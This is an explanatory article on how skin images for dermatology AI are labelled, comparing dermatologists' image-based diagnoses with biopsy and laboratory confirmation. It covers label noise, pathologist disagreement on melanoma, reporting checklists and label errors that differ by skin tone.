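# Image-based labels and biopsy-confirmed diagnosis in dermatology AI

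## Skin diagnosis, photographs and reference standards

Dermatology AI is software that analyzes a picture of skin and returns a diagnosis, a list of likely diagnoses, or a warning that a spot may be cancer. Developers build most of these systems by supervised learning, in which they collect many pictures, attach a diagnosis to each as its label, and adjust the software until its answers match the labels.

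Diagnostic labels for skin images come mainly from biopsies or from the images themselves. A biopsy label is the diagnosis in a pathologist's report on tissue that a doctor removed from the lesion (any abnormal patch, spot or growth). An image label is a diagnosis that a clinician gives from one or more pictures, with at most a short written history, without examining the patient. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* (İsmail Mendi, Kose and colleagues, 2024) describes the Asan dataset, a public collection of 17,125 photographs from a Korean hospital, about three quarters of them with biopsy confirmation. Dermatologists labeled SCIN, a set of more than 10,000 pictures that Google and Stanford gathered from internet users, by looking at the pictures.

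Labeling a photograph takes some of a dermatologist's time but spares the patient the wound and wait of a biopsy. Whether the image-based label is good enough depends a good deal on what a dermatologist can learn in the clinic but not from a photograph.

### How a dermatologist reaches a diagnosis in person

Dermatologists rely on visual examination more than most doctors do. According to Merck Manuals' *Evaluation of the Dermatologic Patient*, experienced clinicians often form a first list of candidate diagnoses from the appearance and distribution of the lesions before they ask the patient anything. This ranked list is called a differential diagnosis, and the clinician shortens or reorders it during the rest of the visit.

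The clinician next asks when and where the problem started, how it spread, what sets it off, which medicines the patient takes, what work they do and where they have travelled. The clinician then examines the whole skin, including the scalp, nails and mucous membranes, both to look for cancers and because a clue to a rash on the arms may be elsewhere on the body. Touch shows whether a spot is rough, hard or lumpy. A dermatoscope, a hand-held magnifier with its own light, shows finer detail.

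If the cause is still unclear, the clinician can do further tests, some of which take only minutes. Benedetti's *Diagnostic Tests for Skin Disorders* describes the usual ones. For a suspected fungal infection, the clinician scrapes scale from the edge of the lesion, adds potassium hydroxide and looks for fungal threads under a microscope. Pressing a glass slide on a red patch shows whether blood has leaked out of the vessels, because leaked blood does not blanch. An ultraviolet lamp makes some infections glow in characteristic colours. Some of these tests can confirm a disease but not rule it out. For example, mites in a scraping prove scabies, but a patient whose scraping contains none may still have it.

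How a rash develops and responds to treatment can provide further evidence for a diagnosis. *Factors Contributing to Diagnostic Discordance* (Lee and Stavert, 2021) describes a 60-year-old man near Boston with itchy pink bumps on his forearm. From a photograph, a dermatologist listed sarcoidosis, an insect bite and several other possibilities, and the man received a steroid cream. Three weeks later, in the clinic, the rash had become a scaly ring. A scraping showed fungal threads, and an antifungal cream cleared the ringworm, which did not return. The same dermatologist made both assessments, so a difference in skill does not explain the changed diagnosis. In the clinic, the dermatologist could see a better-developed rash and test a scraping. Recovery on treatment is weaker evidence than the scraping because many rashes clear on their own.

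### What a picture leaves out

The ringworm case is one of seven in which the clinic diagnosis was not on the list a dermatologist made from pictures. Lee and Stavert chose the seven for that reason, so the cases show how pictures can mislead but not how often this happens.

Photographs lose information about texture. A remote dermatologist assessing a red patch on a man's nose said it was precancerous sun damage (actinic keratosis) if the surface was rough and rosacea if it was smooth. The patch seemed to have a crust in the photograph, but there was none in person, and the diagnosis was widened blood vessels from sun exposure. In another case, a single photograph showed a plaque on a young man's left cheek, and the possible diagnoses included impetigo, ringworm and contact dermatitis. A week later, new lesions had appeared along the area supplied by one facial nerve, a pattern characteristic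 of shingles. A wider or later photograph might well have been enough to diagnose it.

Some diagnostic information is lost when skin is photographed. In one patient, glare looked like a change in the skin. In another, the only pictures were two blurred close-ups, and the remote dermatologist declined to offer any diagnosis. Dutch dermatologists interviewed for *An Exploration of Dutch Dermatologists' Experience and Satisfaction With Teledermatology* also complained of blurry photographs and missing overview shots. A picture of one spot also leaves out the surrounding skin. *Outcomes of Risk-Stratified Face-to-Face and Teledermoscopy Pathways for Skin Lesion Referrals* (2026) records skin cancers that doctors found only because they examined the whole bodies of patients referred for something else.

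Opinions differ somewhat on how much touch matters. *Benefits of Teledermatology for Geriatric Patients* lists the inability to touch the skin among the limits of remote diagnosis, then reports from earlier work that dermatologists stopped regarding it as a major problem and grew much more confident with practice. But greater confidence does not necessarily mean greater accuracy, and even experienced dermatologists cannot feel whether a spot is rough through a screen.

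Someone labelling a dataset usually has less information than any of these remote dermatologists, who could ask the referring doctor for a culture or call the patient in. A labeller gets only the image file and perhaps a line of history.

An in-person examination can also miss the diagnosis. Four of the seven patients later had a biopsy, and in all four it showed a condition the examining dermatologist had not listed. One had a dark bump on the nose, which the dermatologist thought was either a harmless keratosis or a melanoma. It was a basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that seldom spreads.

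### Biopsy, and why most skin never gets one

In a skin biopsy, a doctor removes a sample of skin, usually so that a pathologist can examine it under a microscope, which is called histopathology. DermNet's *Skin biopsy* describes the procedure. The doctor numbs the area with an injection and most often uses a punch, a round blade 2 to 6 mm across, to cut out a small cylinder through the full thickness of the skin. A shave biopsy takes only a superficial slice and needs no stitches, but the pathologist may be unable to tell from it whether a cancer has grown deeper into the skin. If the doctor suspects cancer, it may be better to cut out the whole lesion with a margin of normal skin.

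The laboratory preserves the sample in formalin, sets it in wax and cuts it into very thin slices. Llamas-Velasco, Rozas-Muñoz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Basic Principles of Skin Biopsy Optimization in Dermatopathology* that a 4 mm punch can yield more than 1,200 slices. A pathologist who looks at only a few can miss a small abnormality.

To interpret a biopsy, pathologists need the patient's age, the body site, the course of the disease, recent treatment and, ideally, the clinician's ranked list of suspected diagnoses. Some diseases look alike under the microscope. Lymphomatoid papulosis, which comes and goes, can resemble mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma of the skin, and pathologists use the clinical history to tell them apart. A biopsy label therefore partly reflects the clinician's impression. Errors can also occur between the decision to biopsy and the final report. Llamas-Velasco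 and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20 handoffs in that process; if each were 99% reliable, the whole chain would be right only 82% of the time. That figure is calculated from an assumed reliability, not measured, but it shows why biopsy labels should be checked too, as does the fact that pathologists disagree with each other about the same slide.

A skin biopsy usually leaves a permanent scar, which tends to be worse on the centre of the chest and, according to DermNet, in people of Afro-Caribbean descent. It can also cause bleeding, infection and damage to a small nerve. Infection follows about 1 to 5% of excisions and is very uncommon after a small punch or shave biopsy, although HealthDay's *Skin Biopsies on Inpatients Carry High Complication Rate* reports a much higher complication rate among people already in hospital, particularly for wounds below the waist. *Skin biopsy*, a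 patient guide from the London hospital trust Guy's and St Thomas', says that each sample takes up to half an hour and that results can take six weeks, while DermNet gives one or two weeks for results.

For most rashes, a biopsy adds nothing to the diagnosis. Llamas-Velasco and colleagues advise against biopsy when an inflammatory disease is obvious on examination and the tissue would add no information, or when the wound would be the greater danger, as on a lower leg with poor circulation. Even when a doctor takes a sample, the pathology report may only describe features that fit several diseases, especially if the spot was old, scratched or already treated with steroid cream.

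Doctors don't remove and biopsy every mole because people have many of them and very few become melanoma. Most light-skinned people have about 10 to 40 moles, according to the American Academy of Dermatology. The chance that any one mole turns into melanoma in a given year ranges from 0.0005% in people under 40 to 0.003% (about one in 33,000) in men over 60, according to *Epidemiology of Melanoma*. Removing every mole would leave many patients with dozens of scars for almost no benefit.

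Doctors biopsy what looks suspicious or puzzling and leave the rest. A dataset that includes only biopsied cases inherits this selection, which can lead to verification bias, the distortion that arises when only some cases get the decisive test.

### Clinical photographs and dermatoscopic images

A clinical photograph is an ordinary camera or phone picture of the skin. It can show where a rash is, how far it extends and whether it is symmetrical, but light reflecting off the skin's surface hides much of what is beneath.

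A dermatoscopic image is taken through a dermatoscope, which magnifies the skin and reduces surface reflection. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, explain that these images show colours and structures in the epidermis and upper dermis that the naked eye cannot see. Readers look for named features (a pigment network, dots, globules, streaks, vessels, blue-grey areas) and either recognise the overall pattern or add up a score. A non-polarised dermatoscope usually touches the skin through a layer of liquid, while a cross-polarised one can work without contact, and the two bring out different structures. Two images of the same mole may therefore look different even if the mole has not changed.

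A dermatoscopic image frames one lesion, sometimes only part of a large one, and seldom shows the rest of the skin. This suits moles and tumours, for which dermatologists have well-tested criteria. Rashes have dermatoscopic patterns too, but Federico, Cassalia and colleagues (2025), in *Advancements in Diagnosis of Neoplastic and Inflammatory Skin Diseases*, note that nobody has yet standardised the criteria for reading them. Because "labelled from images" can refer to either dermatoscopic images or ordinary clinical photographs, a dataset's documentation ought to state which kind the labellers saw.

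### What a label does, and how to measure it

During training, the software guesses from an image's pixels, then adjusts its internal settings slightly to bring the guess closer to the label. It does this repeatedly across the whole collection, and a wrong label moves the settings in the wrong direction. During testing, the settings no longer change and the guesses are scored against the labels, so a wrong label changes the software's score but not its actual accuracy.

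The reference standard is the diagnosis used to score a label, a reader or a model. It normally comes from the pathologist's report for a suspected melanoma, and may come from a skin scraping for ringworm. Many papers use the looser term "ground truth", which suggests more certainty than the diagnosis may have.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a model flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it doesn't flag. In a test set of 1,000 pictures of spots, 50 of which are melanomas confirmed by biopsy, a model that flags 45 of the melanomas and 95 of the other 950 spots has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It still produces about two false alarms for every melanoma it finds. Most models produce a score, and the user picks the cut-off above which a spot counts as suspicious. A lower cut-off catches more melanomas but produces more false alarms. The area under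 the curve (AUC) summarizes performance over all cut-offs, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

A model that catches 45 of 50 biopsy-confirmed melanomas has a sensitivity of 90%. Image labels can change that figure even though the model stays the same. If the dermatologists labeling the images mistake five of the melanomas for harmless moles, and these are the same five the model missed, the model appears to catch all 45 labeled melanomas, and its measured sensitivity rises to 100%. If they instead mistake five that the model caught, its measured sensitivity falls to 89% (40 out of 45), and five correct warnings are counted as false alarms.

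Errors in a set of labels are called label noise. The noise is random if it is unrelated to how the picture looks, as when a typist occasionally enters "wart" for "mole". It is systematic if lesions with a certain look regularly get the wrong name. For example, the American Academy of Dermatology warns that the Spitz naevus, a usually pink, dome-shaped mole, can look so much like melanoma that a dermatologist cannot tell by eye. Labellers who call every such mole a melanoma produce systematic noise. Random errors tend to average out over many pictures, but a model can learn systematic errors as if they were a real pattern.

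When a test covers many possible diseases, testers often measure how often the reference diagnosis comes first in the differential diagnosis (top-1 accuracy) or among the first three (top-3 accuracy). If the differential is "eczema, psoriasis, ringworm" and a skin scraping shows ringworm, the case is a top-1 miss and a top-3 hit. Agreement between two dermatologists can also be counted strictly or loosely. *Store-and-Forward Images in Teledermatology* separates exact agreement on a diagnosis from partial agreement, which gives some credit for related diagnoses. An agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing which kind was counted.

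Two readers will also sometimes agree by chance, and kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If two dermatologists each call 90 of 100 spots harmless and 10 suspicious, they would agree on about 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 86, kappa is 0.04 divided by 0.18, or 0.22. On the usual verbal scale, which *Concordance and Accuracy of Teledermatology Using Mobile Phones in the Outpatient Clinic* prints, 0.22 is only "fair" and anything above 0.80 is almost perfect. Kappa measures only consistency, so two dermatologists who both mistake the same Spitz naevus for a melanoma still count as agreeing.

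### Can an image label replace a biopsy?

Put that way, the question has no single answer, because it leaves out the condition and the use.

The appropriate reference standard depends on the condition. For suspected melanoma, it is biopsy. A skin scraping can confirm ringworm in minutes, and a dermatologist can recognise typical shingles on examination, so for these conditions the fair comparison for a photograph-based diagnosis is with the bedside test or the examination.

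The harm a wrong label does depends on how the label is used. In training, a modest number of scattered errors may do little harm if the dataset is large. In testing, a few wrong reference labels can change the conclusion about a model, especially when the disease is rare and the score rests on a few dozen cases. In advising a patient, a single wrong diagnosis can leave a melanoma untreated or lead the patient to use the wrong cream.

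Whether a set of image labels is good enough depends on how often the labels differ from the best diagnosis obtainable for that condition, the direction of the errors, and how much error the intended use can tolerate.

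## What can confirm each kind of skin diagnosis

Anyone judging a set of image labels first needs to know which test could show a label to be wrong. A pathologist can check a dermatologist's label of "melanoma" on a slide, but no laboratory can check a label of "acne". The best comparison available for acne is the opinion of another dermatologist, preferably one who has examined the patient.

### Sorting conditions by the check available

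| Strongest check | Examples | What can go wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Histopathology | Melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, lymphoma of the skin | Pathologists disagree, or the sample misses the cancer |
| Laboratory test | Ringworm (a scraping with potassium hydroxide, or a culture); herpes, shingles and mpox (viral PCR); syphilis (blood test); contact allergy (patch test) | A poor sample gives a false negative; a positive result may have nothing to do with the rash in the picture |
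| Change over time | Moles that stay the same; hives, insect bites and drug rashes that fade | The answer takes days to years, and many rashes clear whatever their cause |
| Clinical judgement alone | Acne, most eczema, vitiligo | Nothing independent of the clinician exists to check against |

Some tests confirm the cause of a pictured skin condition more directly than others. For a viral PCR, a clinician swabs a blister or sore and the laboratory copies any viral genetic material until there is enough to detect. The test identifies the virus, so it can distinguish chickenpox from mpox when the two look alike. A syphilis blood test detects antibodies, some of which usually last for life, so a positive result in someone with a rash may come from an infection cured years earlier. In patch testing, a clinician tapes small amounts of suspect substances to the patient's back for two days, then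 checks for a reaction, and again a few days later. A reaction to nickel shows that the patient is allergic to nickel, but not that nickel caused the rash on their feet.

Checking the skin again later can also show that a label was wrong. A single hive normally fades within a day, so a mark labeled as a hive that stays in the same place for a week is probably something else. Doctors also rephotograph moles they are unsure about after some months, because a melanoma usually changes and a harmless mole in an adult usually doesn't.

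Some tests may be able to refute a label that no test can confirm. No test proves eczema, but a skin scraping full of fungal threads is strong evidence against it, and so is a biopsy that shows mycosis fungoides, a skin lymphoma that can be mistaken for eczema for years. The choice of test therefore depends on which conditions a labeller might have mistaken for eczema. Someone building a set of eczema photographs could ask for scrapings from scaly, ring-shaped patches and biopsies from patches that resist treatment, and accept a dermatologist's diagnosis for the rest.

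### How often pathologists agree about melanoma

Biopsy is the strongest check on a skin cancer diagnosis, but it still depends on a pathologist's reading of a slide. *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) measured how much these readings vary between pathologists. Elmore had a personal reason to study this, since three independent readings of her own skin biopsy had ranged from benign to invasive melanoma.

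The researchers collected 240 biopsies of melanocytic lesions, growths of the skin's pigment-producing cells that range from ordinary moles to melanomas. They divided the biopsies into five sets of 48 and gave one set to each of 187 pathologists in ten US states. Pathologists with the same set looked at the same glass slides, so differences in slide preparation cannot explain their disagreements. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read slides from their set again, in a new order and without knowing that they had seen the cases before.

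The pathologists used an average of ten different terms for each case, and 36 pathologists gave one lesion 18 different names. Many of these terms lead to the same treatment, so Elmore and colleagues grouped them into five classes according to what a surgeon should do next, from nothing more to removing at least a centimetre of surrounding skin and possibly testing a lymph node. A panel of three experienced dermatopathologists (pathologists who specialise in skin) agreed on a reference diagnosis for every case.

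In the results below, a "dysplastic" mole has abnormal-looking cells or structure, and a melanoma "in situ" has not yet grown below the top layer of the skin. The second column groups cases by the panel's diagnosis, and the other two columns group them by the pathologist's first reading.

| Class | Readings that matched the panel | Same pathologist chose the class again | Another pathologist chose the same class |
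|---|---|---|---|
| Common or mildly dysplastic mole | 92% | 77% | 71% |
| Moderately dysplastic mole | 25% | 35% | 25% |
| Severely dysplastic mole or melanoma in situ | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| Thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% | 46% |
| Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% | 77% |

Pathologists matched the panel well on clearly harmless moles, fairly well on thicker melanomas, and poorly on lesions in between. When they disagreed with the panel, they mostly chose a milder diagnosis. They chose one of the two mildest classes in 54% of readings of lesions that the panel called severely dysplastic or melanoma in situ, and in 15% of readings of thin invasive melanomas.

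Elmore and colleagues deliberately filled the sets with difficult lesions. Only a tenth of their cases belonged to the mildest class, compared with 83% in ordinary practice. After adjusting for this, they estimated that a panel would confirm 83% of all US diagnoses of melanocytic biopsies and judge 8% too severe and 9% too mild.

That average combines very different error rates for different labels. Among patients whose pathologist reports an invasive melanoma, the panel would move 16% down to one of the two mildest classes. Among patients with a report in those two classes, it would move only 0.5% up to invasive melanoma. The number of patients moved is about the same in each direction, but there are about 25 times as many mild reports. So in a biopsy-labelled dataset with the ordinary mix of cases, "benign" is a much more reliable label than "invasive melanoma".

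The panel's diagnosis is also an opinion, because no biological test can determine whether a borderline growth is a melanoma. Elmore and colleagues therefore tried two other reference standards: the most common reading among participants with specialist skin training, and the most common among all participants. With either standard, more than 40% of readings in the three middle classes were still wrong. Unlike in routine work, each pathologist had only one slide per case and could not order extra stains or ask a colleague, so routine reports are probably somewhat more reliable than these readings.

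Eight years later, a German team found that specialists agreed more often but still disagreed about the same kinds of lesions. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) used 792 lesions that doctors at eight university hospitals had removed to diagnose or rule out melanoma. Eight pathologists from outside those hospitals, with a median of 34 years' experience, classified digital slides of the lesions as invasive melanoma, melanoma in situ, mole or something else.

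All eight panel members gave the same answer for 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. Kappa was 0.70 overall but 0.43 for melanoma in situ, where the panel was unanimous on only 10 of 73 lesions. All eight agreed on 22% of invasive melanomas up to 1 mm thick, compared with 73% to 81% of thicker ones. Early melanomas, which are the most important for screening software to catch, also have the least certain labels.

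The panel's diagnosis differed from the hospital's original report in 118 cases, or 14.9%. The panel reclassified 53 lesions that hospitals had reported as invasive melanoma, 27 of them as melanoma in situ, 15 as moles and 11 as something else. It also found melanoma, in situ or invasive, in 15 lesions that hospitals had reported as moles.

Some of those 118 changes may be the panel's mistakes, since it saw only standard slides and had none of the special stains that a hospital pathologist can order. In 72 cases fewer than five of the eight panellists agreed, and the most experienced member decided alone. That pathologist, who diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, gave that label to 37 of the 72, which is nearly a fifth of the 199 invasive melanomas in the published dataset. Users of the data could reasonably exclude those 37, or at least check whether their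 results hold without them.

At one of the eight hospitals, reports differed from the panel's in 5.7% of cases, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the five other hospitals with enough cases to compare. At that hospital, two pathologists must look at every melanoma, the laboratory routinely adds special stains for worrying lesions, and dermatologists often pass on what they saw with a microscope on the living skin. The second reader and special stains are a plausible reason for the gap, though the hospital may have had easier cases.

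Other work also suggests that experience and shared definitions help pathologists agree. *Dysplastic Nevi and Superficial Borderline Atypical Melanocytic Lesions* describes a 2016 exercise in which 16 recognised experts diagnosed 48 melanocytic lesions. After the organisers converted the answers to the classes that Elmore later used, kappa was 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.42 for Elmore's community pathologists. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the experts' kappa was weighted, which gives partial credit for a near miss.

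*Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* reports that when two dermatopathologists at a regional melanoma unit re-read 121 melanocytic tumours, they found some discrepancy with the original report in 56% of cases and made a radically different diagnosis in 25%. They reclassified five lesions from benign moles to melanomas. Doctors tend to send such units their doubtful cases, so the rates of disagreement for ordinary biopsies are probably lower.

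### When the sample misses the disease

Even a flawless pathologist can diagnose only the tissue on the slide. *Minimizing sampling error using a unique ink-stained reflectance confocal microscopy-guided biopsy technique* describes a patient with a large pigmented patch. The first biopsy was reported as solar lentigo, a harmless sun spot. The patch still looked suspicious, so the doctors used a confocal microscope, which shows cells in living skin, to choose a second site beside the scar. That sample contained melanoma in situ. A dataset labeled from the first report would have recorded this melanoma as a biopsy-confirmed solar lentigo.

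This is sampling error, and it mostly comes from biopsies that remove only part of a lesion. The same case report cites research in which partial biopsies accounted for over half of the melanomas that pathologists missed. *Primary Cutaneous Melanoma*, a review of recent research on melanoma care, recommends cutting out the whole visible lesion with a margin of 1 to 3 mm in nearly all cases, because this makes the first diagnosis significantly more accurate than a shave or punch biopsy does. Shave biopsy is still common, and in some regions it is becoming more common.

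Doctors sometimes have good reasons to biopsy only part of a lesion. *Variation in initial biopsy technique for primary melanoma diagnosis* summarises Australian guidelines, which allow partial biopsy for large in situ lesions, for large lesions on the face, palms or soles, and where the suspicion of melanoma is low. *Accuracy of Diagnostic Biopsy for Cutaneous Melanoma* adds lesions more than 2 cm across and cases where a large scar would trouble the patient. Biopsy labels are therefore likely to be least reliable for large patches on the face, and a dataset should record whether each label comes from all or part of a lesion.

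A partial biopsy can also detect a melanoma but give the wrong depth. *Effect of changes in Breslow thickness*, a study of melanomas on the palms, soles and nails, reports that punch biopsies tend to underestimate the final thickness. It also cites earlier research in which about 5% of partial biopsies had thickness errors large enough to change the recommended surgery. Measurements from the final excision are therefore better for training a model to predict thickness.

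### Why a biopsy of a rash often yields a pattern

Skin can react to disease in only a limited number of ways. *Spectrum of Non-infectious Erythematous, Papular and Squamous Lesions of the Skin* explains that rashes that look different on the patient can therefore look similar under the microscope. Pathologists call these shared appearances reaction patterns. In the spongiotic pattern, fluid pushes apart the cells of the skin's top layer, which happens in eczema but also in contact allergy, some drug rashes and some fungal infections. In the lichenoid pattern, immune cells crowd along the underside of the top layer, as in lichen planus, some drug reactions and sometimes lupus. The pathologist can often name the pattern with confidence and list diseases that produce it. The clinician then has to choose among them using the patient's history and the look of the rash.

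Discussion between dermatologists and pathologists can change a biopsy diagnosis. Lall and Haroon (2026), in *Inflammatory Dermatoses*, audited 43 inflammatory skin biopsies that had been discussed jointly at one English hospital. Nine ended with a diagnosis of nonspecific inflammation, and the discussion led to an amended diagnosis in six. In one of the six, a pathologist had reported a spongiotic dermatitis, perhaps pityriasis rosea, but the group decided that a form of lupus was more likely after reviewing the history and the appearance of the rash. Another diagnosis changed from dermatofibroma, a benign lump, to granuloma annulare, an inflammatory disease. Only eight of the 43 request forms included both a description of the rash and its duration. The sample is small and contains only cases selected for discussion, so the 14% amendment rate can't be generalized to all biopsies.

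Larger series cover skin biopsies of all kinds, including growths and rashes. In *Skin Biopsy in the Context of Dermatological Diagnosis*, pathologists gave one specific diagnosis for 83.3% of 6,720 biopsies, two or more possibilities for 5.5% and no specific diagnosis for 11.2%. The result was substantially consistent with the clinician's diagnosis in 68%. An Indian series, *Clinicopathological Concordance in 2216 Cases of Skin Biopsy over One Year*, found 61% agreement and cites other studies reporting about 60% to 87%. Part of this variation comes from how agreement is defined. *Retrospective study of histomorphological examination of skin lesion biopsies* notes that the figure depends on that definition, on how much the pathologist knows about the patient and on the type of biopsy. These percentages don't show who was right when the clinician and the pathologist disagreed.

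Pathologists have been tested more directly on psoriasis and eczema, two of the most common rashes. Schmitt, Proksch and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic concordance of dermatopathology and PCR in differentiating eczema from psoriasis*, gave 14 dermatopathologists slides from 73 patients, along with the clinician's first suspected diagnosis. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.31. Kappa was also 0.31 in a separate group of three pathologists who read 72 Czech samples. On average, the 14 dermatopathologists recognised 70% of the psoriasis cases and 82% of the eczema cases. In the 30 cases where fewer than ten of them agreed, their accuracy fell to 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two diseases.

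Schmitt and colleagues took their reference diagnosis from three dermatologists, who reviewed everything in the patient's record, including the family history, the course of the disease, the response to treatment and the original pathology report. The researchers then scored pathologists against this diagnosis, the reverse of the procedure for melanoma. Because the dermatologists had read the pathology report, the reference was not wholly independent of pathology, which if anything should have made the pathologists look more accurate.

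The patients were also harder to diagnose than most. The reference diagnosis matched the clinician's first suspicion in only 48 of the 73 cases, and doctors rarely biopsy a textbook case of psoriasis. The study therefore gives little evidence of how well a pathologist would recognise typical psoriasis, but its cases are the sort of rash that gets a biopsy label in a dataset.

A gene test may eventually provide the independent check that these rashes lack. Schmitt and colleagues measured the activity of two genes in the same tissue, and an automated version of the test matched the reference diagnosis in 87.7% of cases, compared with 76.9% for the pathologists. At least one author is affiliated with Dermagnostix, the company that makes the test, so a group with no stake in the product should repeat the comparison before anyone uses the test to decide labels.

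When a rash dataset's labels are described as biopsy-confirmed, users should ask whether they record the pathologist's wording or the clinician's final diagnosis. The pathologist may have described only a tissue pattern. The clinician's diagnosis, made after reading the pathology report and seeing how the patient fared, is usually the better label.

### The CLEAR Derm rule

The main professional guidance on this question is the CLEAR Derm checklist, from a working group of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. The collaboration runs a large public archive of skin images that many developers use to train their models. *Checklist for Evaluation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Reports in Dermatology* (Daneshjou, Barata and colleagues, 2021) lists 25 items that a paper about a dermatology model should report. All 19 members of the group approved the final text after two rounds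 of comments.

The authors call histopathology the gold standard for malignant growths. Researchers who label cancers another way should discuss the bias that may result, including the expected label noise. Where no histopathology exists, as for many benign growths and inflammatory diseases, researchers should clearly describe and justify their labelling method, such as monitoring for change or expert consensus. The authors acknowledge that even histopathology labels can be noisy, citing Elmore's study, and that the field still needs research to establish gold standards for conditions that histopathology does not confirm.

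The rule has two gaps. Its examples for non-cancers leave out laboratory tests, although a scraping or swab is a stronger check on an infection than agreement among dermatologists about a photograph. It also asks for histopathology where the diagnosis is cancer, but a melanoma that a labeller has mistaken for a mole is not sent to a pathologist, because it is labelled benign. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a 2026 review, makes a similar compromise by including studies that used follow-up or expert consensus in place of histopathology, but only for benign lesions that had not been cut out.

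The working group does not appear to have revised CLEAR Derm since 2021. Daneshjou and colleagues based the checklist on STARD, a general standard for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, while a version for AI was still in preparation. That version, STARD-AI, came out in 2025, according to *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* reports that it covers where a dataset came from and how people annotated it. STARD-AI applies to all of medicine, so it does not specify which test suits which rash.

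The *Journal of the American Academy of Dermatology*'s policy page, *Author Use of Artificial Intelligence*, requires anyone submitting a paper on dermatology AI to follow the CLEAR Derm checklist and upload a completed copy with the manuscript. Liu (2022) used all 25 items on the checklist to grade studies of skin-lesion software, scoring each item as fully, partly or not met.

Soe, Kusnandar and colleagues (2025), in *Use of AI in Identification of Sexually Transmitted Infections and Anogenital Dermatoses*, scored 140 studies against the CLEAR Derm checklist and found inadequate reporting in every part of it. Only 17 studies had validated their image diagnoses by laboratory test, clinicians' review of the images, or both. Most used public image collections, whose users generally cannot go back to the patient for a swab. Of the 140 studies, 110 were about mpox, which a laboratory can confirm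 by PCR.

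## Skin cancer: how often labels from images disagree with biopsy

To measure how often image labels are wrong, researchers show dermatologists pictures of biopsied lesions without the pathology reports, then count how often the dermatologists' diagnoses disagree with the reports. For skin cancer, the disagreement rate depends heavily on the type of cancer and on how the researchers chose their cases.

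### Dermatologists reading photographs of biopsied lesions

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) ran this test on light and dark skin in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. They built the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset from lesions that doctors at Stanford's clinics biopsied between 2010 and 2020. Staff there photograph every lesion they biopsy, usually with a clinic smartphone held about six inches away.

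The researchers recorded skin tone by Fitzpatrick type, a six-step scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Dermatologists devised the scale to describe how skin reacts to sun, and it is now a common but rough measure of skin colour. For each lesion on type V or VI skin, they looked for one on type I or II skin with the same pathological diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age, from the same three-year period. If they found no exact match, they accepted a similar diagnosis. They also kept lesions on type III and IV skin that they found in the search, without matching them.

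The final set has 656 images. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, a later study that reused them, reports that they came from 570 patients. Of the 656 lesions, 171 were malignant and 485 benign. A dermatologist and a dermatopathologist classified them from the pathology reports and used extra laboratory tests to settle borderline cases. For example, they counted one unusual mole-like growth as malignant because a stain showed that its cells had lost p16, a protein that restrains cell division.

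Three other dermatologists, with 5, 9 and 27 years of experience, then judged from each photograph, without a time limit, whether the lesion was benign or malignant. The label that at least two of them chose became the majority label.

The majority label was correct for 71% of the 171 cancers and 67% of the 485 benign lesions. It was wrong for about 50 cancers and 160 benign lesions, roughly a third of the total. Error rates should be lower for ordinary spots, because a doctor had already found these lesions worrying enough to biopsy.

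Rare diseases account for most of the missed cancers. The researchers set aside 92 images of uncommon conditions, generally those affecting fewer than 1 person in 10,000. On the remaining 564 images, sensitivity rose to 88%, while specificity stayed at 67%. By subtraction, the readers caught only 13 or 14 of the 48 uncommon cancers. The 48 included Kaposi sarcoma, mycosis fungoides, leukaemia in the skin and cancers that had spread from elsewhere in the body.

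### Uneven errors on light and dark skin

The majority labels were wrong in different ways on light and dark skin.

| | Types I–II | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers labelled malignant | 84% (41 of 49) | 40% (19 of 48) |
| Common cancers labelled malignant | 93% (39 of 42) | 62% (10 of 16) |
| Benign lesions labelled benign | 60% | 79% |
| AUC, all diseases | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| AUC, common diseases | 0.80 | 0.81 |

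The main text of Daneshjou and colleagues' paper gives the first pair of sensitivities as 0.72 and 0.59. The figures above come from the supplementary table, which is almost certainly right, so quoting the main text would understate the gap. The reported p-value of 0.0000088 is consistent with 41 of 49 against 19 of 48, whereas a difference between 72% and 59% in groups this small could easily be due to chance. Averaging sensitivity and specificity in each group also gives 0.72 and 0.59, allowing for rounding.

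Much of that gap comes from the mix of cancers. The team matched the two groups on the number of malignant lesions but not on the type of cancer. Uncommon cancers made up 32 of the 48 malignant lesions on dark skin and only 7 of the 49 on light skin. The readers caught about 28% of the uncommon cancers in both groups (9 of 32 and 2 of 7), although seven cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

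Among common cancers, the readers still did worse on dark skin. The difference is statistically significant, but it is based on 16 photographs, six of which the readers got wrong.

The AUC figures suggest that this remaining difference arose because the readers called lesions malignant more readily on light skin. Daneshjou and colleagues calculated the AUC from the number of dermatologists who voted "malignant", so it measures how well the votes ranked cancers above benign lesions. For common diseases, the ranking was equally good on light and dark skin. However, the readers called 40% of the benign lesions on light skin malignant, compared with 21% of those on dark skin.

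The labels' errors differ systematically by skin tone. Lesions labeled benign were more often malignant on dark skin (19%) than on light skin (8%), while false cancer labels were more common on light skin. A single error rate for the whole dataset would hide this difference.

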